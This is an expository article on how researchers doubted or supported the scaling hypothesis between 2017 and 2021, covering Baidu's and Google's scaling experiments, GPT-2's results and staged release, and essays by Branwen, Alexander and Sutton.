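# Early skepticism toward the scaling hypothesis in AI research, 2017 to 2021

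## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks keep getting more capable as people make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. A few researchers had held the idea for decades, but most of the public evidence for it appeared between 2017 and 2021, first in curves showing how performance changed with scale and then in two language models from the American company OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Many researchers, laboratories and commentators doubted the idea in those years or thought it unimportant. Their doubts differed because the name covered several claims that need different evidence.

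### How a language model learns from text

A language model is trained to predict text. Given a passage such as "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The training procedure then shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly to make the token that the writer actually used more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Because the text itself supplies the correct answers, nobody has to label it, and ordinary web pages can serve as training data.

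A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and model size is usually measured by counting them. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters that reads 10 billion tokens needs about 60 billion billion operations.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In bits, the loss is 1 for a probability of one half, 3 for one eighth, and 0 for certainty. Researchers average the loss over text they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero, since a writer can continue most sentences in more than one way.

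Pretraining is this kind of training on a large body of general text, such as web pages, before anyone uses the model for a particular task. A downstream task is a test or use other than text prediction, such as deciding whether a film review is favorable. A developer can prepare a pretrained model for that task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on several thousand reviews labeled favorable or unfavorable. This changes the model's parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user types three English words, each with its French translation, then a fourth English word, and the model continues the pattern. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 such examples, whereas fine-tuning usually takes thousands or more.

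### What a power law promises

A power law relates two quantities so that multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, every tenfold increase in parameters might multiply the loss by 0.8 (an invented figure).

| Parameters | Loss (bits per token) | Fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4.00 | |
| 10 million | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 million | 2.56 | 0.64 |
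| 1 billion | 2.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 billion | 1.64 | 0.41 |

The loss is 4 × (N / 1,000,000)^−0.097, where N is the number of parameters and the exponent sets how fast the loss falls. The points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, so someone who has trained only the three smallest models can extend the line to forecast the loss of the other two. A formula like this, fitted to real training runs, is called a scaling law.

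The table gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism about scaling. The ratio between rows is constant, so there is no sign of a limit, but each step requires far more resources than the one before and reduces the loss by less. The exponents measured in practice are also small. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute, if the law held that far. They expected the curve to flatten at some point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the law with a constant floor on the loss that no amount of compute removes. Zhao treats the law as a regularity of one experimental setup, which may fail when the data, training method or network design changes.

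### Four claims under one name

People who argued about scaling in these years were arguing about at least four propositions:

1. Loss falls predictably with scale.
2. Task performance follows.
3. The gain is worth its price.
4. Scale alone leads to general intelligence, meaning competence across roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do.

The term is still used loosely. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses "scaling hypothesis" for the expectation that larger models trained on more data perform predictably better on more and more tasks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses it for the much larger claim that more parameters, data and compute, perhaps with some design refinements, will produce systems approaching general intelligence. The meaning of "scale" has also widened. Between 2017 and 2021 it mostly meant bigger models and more pretraining, but the *International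 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains increasingly to training after pretraining and to extra computation while a model answers.

A lower loss does not by itself show that a model performs better on tasks. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it does, and noted that a smooth curve might hide qualitative changes. A few months later, Brown and colleagues wrote that loss correlates well with performance on many downstream tasks. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or jumped suddenly. A sudden jump is still an improvement, so the result is stronger evidence against forecasting task scores than against the idea that scale raises them.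 In one sense, loss and ability are tightly linked. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models which reach the same loss on the same pretraining data have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. It can still be hard to predict what those capabilities will be.

Whether the gain from scaling is worth the price is partly a judgment about money, which scaling curves can't settle. One contemporary estimate put the cost of GPT-3's training run at around $5 million. A university department and a national government could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the gain was worth that much.

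The claim that scaling will lead to general intelligence requires the largest inference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records the view that continued scaling, possibly combined with refinements of existing methods, could bring systems to a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks, and notes that this view draws support from the consistency of scaling laws. But scaling laws describe only how loss changes with scale. They don't specify a level of loss at which a system becomes generally intelligent, or guarantee that such a level lies above the floor that loss approaches as systems scale.

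A person can accept that loss falls predictably and still reject the claim about general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took roughly this position in an October 2020 post quoted in The Next Web's article *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020). He compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude airplanes to reach the moon. The airplanes may set real altitude records, but reaching the moon requires another kind of vehicle. Other skeptics might expect the curves to bend soon, trust the curves but doubt that they mattered for any useful task, or grant the usefulness but prefer to spend the money on other research. Evidence that refuted one of these positions could leave the others intact.

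The line between skeptics and advocates was not sharp. The writer Gwern Branwen, who later became one of the best-known advocates of scaling, admitted that before GPT-3 he had thought the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

That admission comes from Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 that also distinguished two versions of the idea. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers find a design that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger versions of it. More sophisticated behavior will then appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its tasks and data. Branwen suggests that powerful networks would be scaled-up weak ones,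 just as human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

The weak scaling hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind, holds that general intelligence requires the right algorithms, which researchers must invent and tune piece by piece, in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain one module at a time. Scale still matters a great deal on this view, because the modules will be very large and expensive, compute helps researchers find the algorithms, and once a system reaches the level of a rat, a human-level system is more of the same. A believer in the weak version can therefore accept the claims about loss, tasks and price in full while disputing that scale alone is enough for general intelligence.

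"Alone" slightly overstates the strong view, which presupposes a suitable design and training target. Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now heads its rival Anthropic, described his own version to Patel (2026) in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dates it to a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he recalls listing seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the computation numerically stable. On this account, clever new methods matter little. Amodei also recalls that in 2019 he gave the idea about even odds, which he thought was far higher than almost anyone else would have given it. He was speaking in 2026, after events had favored him, but his account suggests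 that even a committed insider did not consider the matter settled.

### Why predicting text might require intelligence

To explain why a program that guesses the next word might learn to reason, Branwen asks what remains to be predicted as the model improves. The essay measures what is left in bits per character. Its figures are only illustrative and come from watching small networks train.

A model that knows nothing about text needs 8 bits to predict each character. Knowing how often each letter and the space occur reduces this to about 5. Learning vocabulary, spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4, though the output is still nonsense. Learning associations between words, such as that a passage that mentions Jefferson may well mention Washington, brings it below 3. Sentences begin to make sense near 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the model can pass for a human writer for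 a few sentences at a time. People doing the same task need about 0.7 bits per character.

By then the model has learned the easy regularities. Its remaining errors are things like a character who is dead in one sentence and alive ten sentences later, ice cream that melts in a freezer, or an essay whose paragraphs never build toward its conclusion. To predict such passages well, a model has to keep track of causes, physical facts, and what different people in a story know and want. If it could predict the next character in every text as well as a person could, including in a mathematics lesson or an interrogation designed to catch it out, it could do any job that consists of writing text. Branwen asks how anyone could then deny that it understood.

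The last, very small improvements in a language model's loss may contain most of what people would call thinking. In a 70-character sentence where only knowledge of a person's sex decides between "he" and "she", a model that guesses at random has one more bit of loss than a model that knows, or about 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Mistakes about who is alive or dead add far less to the average loss, because fewer passages depend on that knowledge. If thinking does lie in such small improvements, they would be worth paying for even as the loss curve flattens, but the training signal for reasoning would be extremely weak.

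What the argument establishes is conditional: if the loss became low enough, the model would have to be intelligent. Whether training can get it there is a separate matter, and Branwen concedes as much, comparing the reasoning to a magic trick that never seemed convincing before the results came in. Theorists already knew of algorithms that solve artificial intelligence in principle and would need a computer larger than the universe. Text prediction might have been another of these. The essay lists several ways in which it could have failed:

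- The subtle lessons might be so rare in ordinary writing that a model would need more text than exists.
- The networks might be far too small to absorb anything below the surface, and the size they needed might be out of reach.
- The design might be incapable of abstraction, so that performance would level off however long training went on.
- A model might go on lowering its loss by storing more and more facts, without ever arriving at reasoning.

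Branwen's reply to the worry about stored facts is that a network can memorize some sums more easily than it can represent addition, but it cannot memorize every sum on the internet, and with enough varied examples the most compact way to predict sums is to add. This mechanism is plausible, and Branwen offers it as a conjecture about questions researchers were still debating. The other worries were about quantities, and the main answer to them was that GPT-3's loss had continued along the predicted line. Even so, by a rough extrapolation that Branwen calls irresponsible, matching human prediction through scale alone would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. The curve also didn't show what a model would be able to do at any point along it. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and had no forecast of what a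 larger model would learn.

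## The first measured scaling curves, 2017 and 2018

The Chinese search company Baidu was plotting curves of this kind years before GPT-3. Dario Amodei joined its Silicon Valley laboratory in November 2014 to work on speech recognition. In a late 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls that people in the field kept saying they lacked the right algorithms. As a newcomer, he tried a larger network, more recordings and longer training, and each helped. He says he took no precise measurements and at first suspected that the effect was specific to speech.

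The laboratory did publish some numbers in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), its paper on a speech recognizer for English and Mandarin. The team trained a network of 68 million parameters on larger and larger portions of its English recordings. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the system gets wrong, was 29.2% with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000. The first tenfold increase in data cut the errors by more than half, and the second cut them by 39%.

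Greg Diamos, another member of the laboratory, gives a fuller account of how the work began in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*, a podcast transcript. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team, varied every setting of the speech system in turn, and one of the plots suggested that a very simple equation linked accuracy to the amount of data and the size of the network. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and asked them to find out whether the relationship was real. He says they spent about a year trying to disprove it and failed.

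### The 2017 experiment

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They measured how error on unseen examples changed with the amount of training data in four kinds of task: German-to-English translation, language modeling (by word and by character), image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they used network designs that were, or had recently been, among the best available.

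They shuffled each training set and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. The word models, for example, trained on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection. On the smallest shard, the researchers tried many smaller versions of the network, with fewer or narrower layers, and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They then moved to the next shard, estimated how much larger the network should be, and searched again around that size, often adjusting the training settings as well. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training.

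Searching for the best model size at every step matters because a small network eventually stops improving with more data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. Someone who tested only the smaller model could have concluded that speech recognition had reached its limit.

With the network allowed to grow, Hestness and colleagues found a power law in every domain. Writing m for the number of training examples, the error was approximately

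error = α × m^β

where α and the exponent β are constants for the task, and β is negative because the error falls. Earlier theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. A coin gives the intuition for −0.5: someone who estimates the chance of heads by counting tosses needs four times as many tosses to halve the typical error. The measured exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and no theory accounted for them. They also depended on the yardstick. On images, the exponent was −0.31 for the network's first guess but −0.49 when the researchers counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the top five guesses.

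Better designs did not make the curves steeper. Two quite different kinds of word model had almost the same exponent as each other, as did two kinds of speech recognizer. In the character models, changing the training method lowered the whole curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything that affected the exponent.

With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did no better than chance. On the largest subsets of the training data, error began to drift above the trend line, though more careful tuning closed much of the gap. The researchers often ran out of GPU memory at these sizes, and their longest runs took six weeks. They expected every real task to have a floor below which error cannot fall, but none of their experiments had reached one.

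### What it costs to halve the error

Under this formula, halving the error requires a training set 2^(1/|β|) times as large, where |β| is the exponent without its minus sign.

| Task and measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical prediction | −0.5 | 4 times |
| Image classification (loss) | −0.35 | 7 times |
| Speech recognition (characters wrong) | −0.30 | 10 times |
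| Translation (tokens wrong) | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Character prediction (loss) | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Word prediction (loss) | −0.07 | 20,000 times |

When exponents are this small, slight differences between them have a large effect. One of the word models had an exponent of −0.066 instead of −0.07, which raises the factor from 20,000 to about 36,000.

An optimist could argue that progress in AI had depended on someone having a good idea, which Hestness and colleagues called "unreliable epiphany", and that scaling offered a second route with returns a company could calculate in advance. Each faster generation of chips would bring a predictable gain in accuracy. Researchers could also save computation by comparing designs on small datasets and scaling up only the best one, since the ranking should stay the same on larger datasets.

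The same table could also support a pessimistic view. If better designs only shift the curve, halving the loss would still require 20,000 times as much data, and the larger networks needed to absorb that data would require more computation. The result also didn't clearly favor more data over better designs. On a curve as flat as the one for words, a design that lowers the loss by 10% helps about as much as five times the data.

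The pessimist's figure for language is misleading in one respect, because it treats halving the loss as a natural goal. The best word models of the time had a loss of about 4.9 bits per word, and the unavoidable uncertainty in English was estimated at about 3.6. No amount of data could have halved the loss, because that would have put it well below this minimum. The loss could have fallen by only about a quarter, which would have required about 100 times as much data.

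The cost of scaling also depends on the price of data. Speech recognition had a favorable exponent, but people have to transcribe the recordings. Language modeling had the worst exponents of the four domains, but its training text needs no labels. Amodei cites the supply of text, trillions of words, as one reason he came to see language as the place to scale.

The experiment was good evidence that loss falls predictably, at least over a few-hundredfold increase in data and for networks of up to about 200 million parameters. It also provided evidence about task performance in speech, images and translation, where the researchers measured errors on the task itself, but for language they measured only how well the networks predicted text.

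### Projections beyond human accuracy

Three members of the group, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), then estimated in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* how much computing it would take to follow the curves to lower error. They collected targets from experts and from earlier estimates of the lowest achievable error, and extended each curve to its target. They also calculated how long one pass through the larger training set this required would take on a single high-end chip of the day, generously assuming unlimited memory.

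| Task | Best result then | Target | Growth in data | Growth in parameters | One pass on one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters wrong | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% wrong | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |
| Word prediction | 4.9 bits per word | 3.6 | 100 times | 23 times | about 84 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces wrong | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
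| Character prediction | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |

Speech and images looked feasible, since about 100 chips working in parallel could complete a pass through the data in less than a day. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language would require significant innovation beyond existing ways of dividing up the work. But they estimated that with 2,048 chips, a very large but conceivable number for one experiment in 2019, and a network design that needed less computation, the word model's time would fall from 84 years to about a week.

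The projected model sizes were roughly in line with where the field was going. The word model would have had 24 billion parameters and the character model 146 billion, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. The projected running times were less accurate because they assumed recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and are hard to spread over many chips. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a Google design that allowed faster training and much larger models, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. The 84-year projection was therefore too pessimistic as a forecast, though the curves couldn't be used to predict the effect of a new design.

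### Google's image experiment

A few months before the Baidu paper, a team at Google and Carnegie Mellon University ran a larger experiment on images alone and described the result quite differently. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that networks had grown larger and chips more powerful every year since 2012, but researchers still trained on the same million or so labeled images. The team instead used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had assigned the labels, and about a fifth of them were wrong. Training took two months on 50 GPUs.

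The extra data helped on every task they tried. On a standard test of finding objects in photographs, pretraining on the large collection raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7, and adding the usual million images raised it to 37.4. When they pretrained on samples of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, the scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. In their discussion, they described the prospect as "modest performance improvements" from "exponential increases of the data".

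Hestness and colleagues called Sun and colleagues' logarithmic law curious, since the same kind of data had given them a power law. In a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in data adds a fixed number of points to the score, while in a power law it removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. The two are almost impossible to tell apart over a short range, and Sun and colleagues had data spanning only a thirtyfold range. In an invented example, accuracy is 60% with 10 million images and 65% with 100 million. The logarithmic law then predicts 70% for a billion images and the power law 69.4%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide.

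The logarithmic law is, if anything, the more hopeful of the two, because it eventually reaches a perfect score, while the power law keeps slowing down. The Google result sounded discouraging because of its wording, but Sun and colleagues hoped to persuade their field to build bigger datasets. They warned that their figures probably understated the benefit of more data, because they had tuned their training methods on a million images and had no time to search for better ones.

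Sun and colleagues also offered an explanation for why another team, training earlier on 100 million Flickr photographs, had seen performance level off. They attributed this partly to the photographs but mainly to the networks, which they considered too small to benefit. In their own tests, a 152-layer network gained considerably more from the 300 million images than a 50-layer one did. Baidu's small speech models had leveled off in the same way, so at least some of the apparent failures of more data to help were due to undersized networks.

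*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, still listed the logarithmic description among the main findings about very large image collections. By then Google had a collection of nearly 3 billion images. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), switching to it from the 300-million-image collection produced a better model, even when nothing else was enlarged.

### Reception and the dispute over credit

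The Baidu paper drew praise within months. Adrian Colyer, who wrote a blog explaining computer science papers, found it in Nathan Benaich's summary of AI news for the first quarter of 2018. Colyer's post *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018) calls it "a really wonderful study" with implications that could extend to company strategy. Colyer concluded that better designs have limited impact compared with more data, and wrote that more data puts a developer on an exponential path of improvement. A reader objected that a power law this shallow is not exponential. Colyer agreed and corrected the sentence, adding that extra data helps more when there is little of it than it does later on.

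It is harder to show that the paper influenced any spending. Diamos says that Amodei understood the implications better than anyone in the group and took the idea into GPT-2. But Amodei had left Baidu and joined OpenAI by 2016, and he is not one of the 2017 paper's nine authors, so what he took to OpenAI was his experience with speech. He told Big Technology that the "very smooth trends" at Baidu had a big impact on him, but when he describes becoming convinced, he points to OpenAI's own models. In the podcast interview he credits early results from the first GPT with convincing him about language, and in a16z's *Improving AI* he describes GPT-2 in 2019 as the decisive moment.

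The discovery of scaling laws has since become a point of some pride. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports that people in AI circles argued over the question again after Amodei's podcast interview. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography *Greg Diamos* credits Diamos with the discovery and with the first paper, two years before OpenAI. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, again traced the idea to the speech work of 2014.

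Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published their scaling curves before OpenAI, whose scaling paper appeared only in 2020, but they did not claim to be the first to see such a curve. They cited theoretical work from the early 1990s and a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, in which software learned to choose between easily confused words and its error seemed to follow a power law up to a billion words of text. They claimed that their new contribution was showing the breadth of the pattern across tasks and network designs. They chose the size of the network to suit the data, whereas OpenAI's researchers also measured how loss depended on parameters and compute, which a laboratory has to budget for.

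## GPT-2 and the argument over general methods, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, roughly seven times as many as the largest networks in Baidu's experiment. It was a transformer with nearly the same design as the original GPT of 2018. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of that model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data.

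OpenAI found GPT-2's training data through Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them. Most earlier language models were trained on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explained that they wanted more variety, but existing scrapes of the whole web contained a lot of unintelligible text. So they collected the pages behind 45 million Reddit links with at least three points from other users' votes. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, they had about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

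### Tasks without task-specific training

Researchers usually built translation and summarization systems by training them on thousands of labeled examples. Radford and colleagues instead tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, a setting called zero-shot. They thought this might work because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. Someone who quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English has supplied a translation example, and a model that predicts the English well has in effect translated the French. A model that predicted all text perfectly would also get every answer in that text right, but it was much less clear that training could come close to this. In preliminary experiments, models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than from labeled examples.

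The researchers had to pose each task as a passage for the model to continue. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and kept the first three sentences the model generated. For translation, they wrote several English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. Giving examples this way is few-shot prompting, though the paper groups the translation results with the zero-shot results.

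They trained four models of different sizes on the same text.

| Test | 117 million parameters | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million | Previous best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last word of a long passage (% right) | 46.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 59.2 |
| Missing noun in a children's book (% right) | 87.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Wikipedia text (bits per character) | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
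| Penn Treebank, a small text collection (perplexity) | 65.9 | 47.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| One Billion Word collection (perplexity) | 75.2 | 55.7 | 44.6 | 42.2 | 21.8 |

Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better. A perplexity of 36 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely words. The largest model set records on seven of the eight language modeling datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, even though most of the earlier record holders had trained on the dataset they were tested on. GPT-2 set the last-word record only after the researchers filtered out very common words. Before that, it often continued the sentence when it should have ended it, and it scored 52.7%.

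These tests are all close to what GPT-2 was trained to do. On tasks further from plain text prediction, the largest model did much worse.

| Task | GPT-2 | Simple baseline | Best specialized systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a document (F1 score) | 55 | | nearly 89 |
| Summarization (average ROUGE score) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences | 32.8 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 11.5 | | 33.5 |
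| Factual questions (% right) | 4.1 | 1.0 | 30 to 50 |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how closely a system's wording matches reference answers written by people. GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and copying the first three sentences would have scored 31.6. The summaries also garbled details, such as how many cars were in a crash. But without the prompt "TL;DR:", the score fell by 6.4 points, so the prompt did get the model to do something like summarizing.

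The translation score surprised Radford and colleagues because they had tried to remove all non-English pages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than comparable translation systems used. On questions about a document, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, though it often seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the text. Radford tried 100 of the factual questions and got 14 right.

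The 8 million web pages used to train GPT-2 might have contained test passages, which would have let the model score well by copying. The researchers looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the training text and the test sets, and found an average overlap of 3.2%. The test sets had a larger overlap, 5.9%, with their own official training sets. Dropping every overlapping passage lowered the last-word score only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

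### What four model sizes could show

The evidence on loss was good, but it came from only four model sizes, too few to show whether the improvement was about to level off. Loss fell with each increase in size, on both the training text and held-out pages, and even the largest model still underfit the data. Radford and colleagues cited Hestness and colleagues and wrote that similar trends seemed to continue past a billion parameters, with much more noise between tasks. They fitted no formula, but their figures allow a rough one. On the Wikipedia text, loss fell from 1.17 to 0.98 bits as parameters increased 13-fold, so each doubling multiplied it by about 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues reported the same factor a year later from a far larger set of experiments.

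Task scores mostly rose with size too, but less regularly. The score on the children's book test stopped improving after the third model. On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question. The largest model got 5.3 times as many right as the smallest. A researcher who had tested only the smallest model could reasonably have concluded that language models don't learn facts. Radford and colleagues suggested that small size had been a major reason neural networks had done poorly on such questions.

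GPT-2 gave little reason to think the gain was worth its price. The paper contains no training cost, and OpenAI judged the zero-shot results "far from use-able" in practice. It had not yet tested a fine-tuned version on standard benchmarks, though most developers would have used the model that way. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, later described the zero-shot tricks as a demonstration that nobody would want to use for real work. nostalgebraist was impressed that the model did so well with so little preparation, as with a child prodigy. On this view the value lay mainly in what a larger model might do, and OpenAI wrote that it expected further gains from more compute and data.

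GPT-2 could write a coherent page, which earlier models could not, but it also made basic errors about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that it produced reasonable text in about half its attempts on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and less often on technical subjects.

### How the release shaped the reception

OpenAI published the paper but only the smallest of the four models. It withheld the others, along with the training code and the dataset, because it feared that people would use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work. In May it released the 345-million-parameter model and adopted what it called a staged release, with larger versions to follow one at a time. Solaiman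 (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals between releases allowed time to analyze risks and benefits. The third model followed in August and the full one on November 5. By then other laboratories had released larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its final release announcement, *GPT-2* (2019).

Much of the first reaction was about publicity. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* that journalists had received early access to the results, while he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. Soumith Chintala, who created the programming library PyTorch, wrote in a post reproduced in KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) that he thought OpenAI had blurred two messages: that language models were getting powerful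 and people should discuss it, and that OpenAI had a world-conquering machine. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, asked in an essay copied by Zeus News why the model was news at all.

Others objected mainly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. In posts collected by Packt Hub, two AI researchers criticized the decision. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, blocking attempts to reproduce the work, and presenting an active research area as if nobody had worked on it before. Mark Riedl called GPT-2 good work but thought withholding it made it look better than it was and stopped others from replicating it. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI*, published in The Gradient, argued for releasing the model, and the magazine then ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. According to CSET, a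 think tank at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that a laboratory had begun to think about publication norms.

None of these complaints implies that larger models would stop improving. The charge that GPT-2 was nothing special came closest. Jeremy Howard, writing the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), listed it among the main reactions of academic language researchers, who he said were largely negative. The charge was fair as a comment on the design, but the main finding was that an existing design did much more when enlarged, and anyone looking for a new method would have missed it. Nostalgebraist summed up the paper's point as being that making a transformer bigger "sounds dumb and too easy", yet amazing things happen when you do it.

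The staged release also made that finding harder to check. For almost three months, the public could run only a model the size of the original GPT, with about 8% of GPT-2's parameters. The evidence for scale came from comparing four models, and most critics had to rely on the published results for the three larger ones.

### Scott Alexander and the pattern matcher

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took GPT-2 more seriously than most. The first of his two essays on it, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, compared GPT-2's stories to dreams. In a battle scene based on *The Lord of the Rings*, GPT-2 got the genre and the cast right, but characters appeared and vanished and the number of magic rings changed. Alexander argued that the brain is also largely a prediction machine, and suggested that any weak predictor may sound like this when it runs unchecked.

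A machine learning researcher wrote back that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served an unappetizing slurry. Alexander quoted the objection at the start of the second essay, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also carried. He replied that people do this too, but blend more finely. In his example, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and the best keeps only the idea and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism.

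That essay, Alexander's *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* (2019), also pointed to small skills that nobody had taught GPT-2, such as counting from one to five or matching a phrase to its acronym. If prediction could produce these, Alexander thought, it might eventually produce reasoning. Alexander imagined giving a similar model near-infinite text and computing power, then asking it to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. The simplest way to predict the next step of every proof is probably to model mathematics itself, so the program might find the proof through prediction alone. Alexander said the essay was meant to "play down humans" rather than play up GPT-2.

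This answers the claim that a pattern matcher can never reason, but the argument has two gaps. First, it assumes "near-infinite" resources, so it can't show that scaling is practical. Second, a language model learns to predict what people write, and people have written many failed proofs about P and NP, so a very good predictor might produce another.

### Sutton's argument

A month after GPT-2 appeared, Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay that makes a broader case for relying on computation. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argued from the history of AI research and did not mention GPT-2.

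Sutton argues that a researcher has roughly the same amount of computing power throughout a project of a year or two, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. This works and is satisfying. But the price of computation keeps falling, and after some years, methods that can use far more of it overtake the handcrafted ones, whose built-in knowledge has made them too complicated to benefit. According to Sutton, two kinds of method seem able to use any amount of computation: search, which examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning.

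Sutton's examples come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in the board game Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build programs that can make discoveries themselves, rather than programs that contain what people have already discovered.

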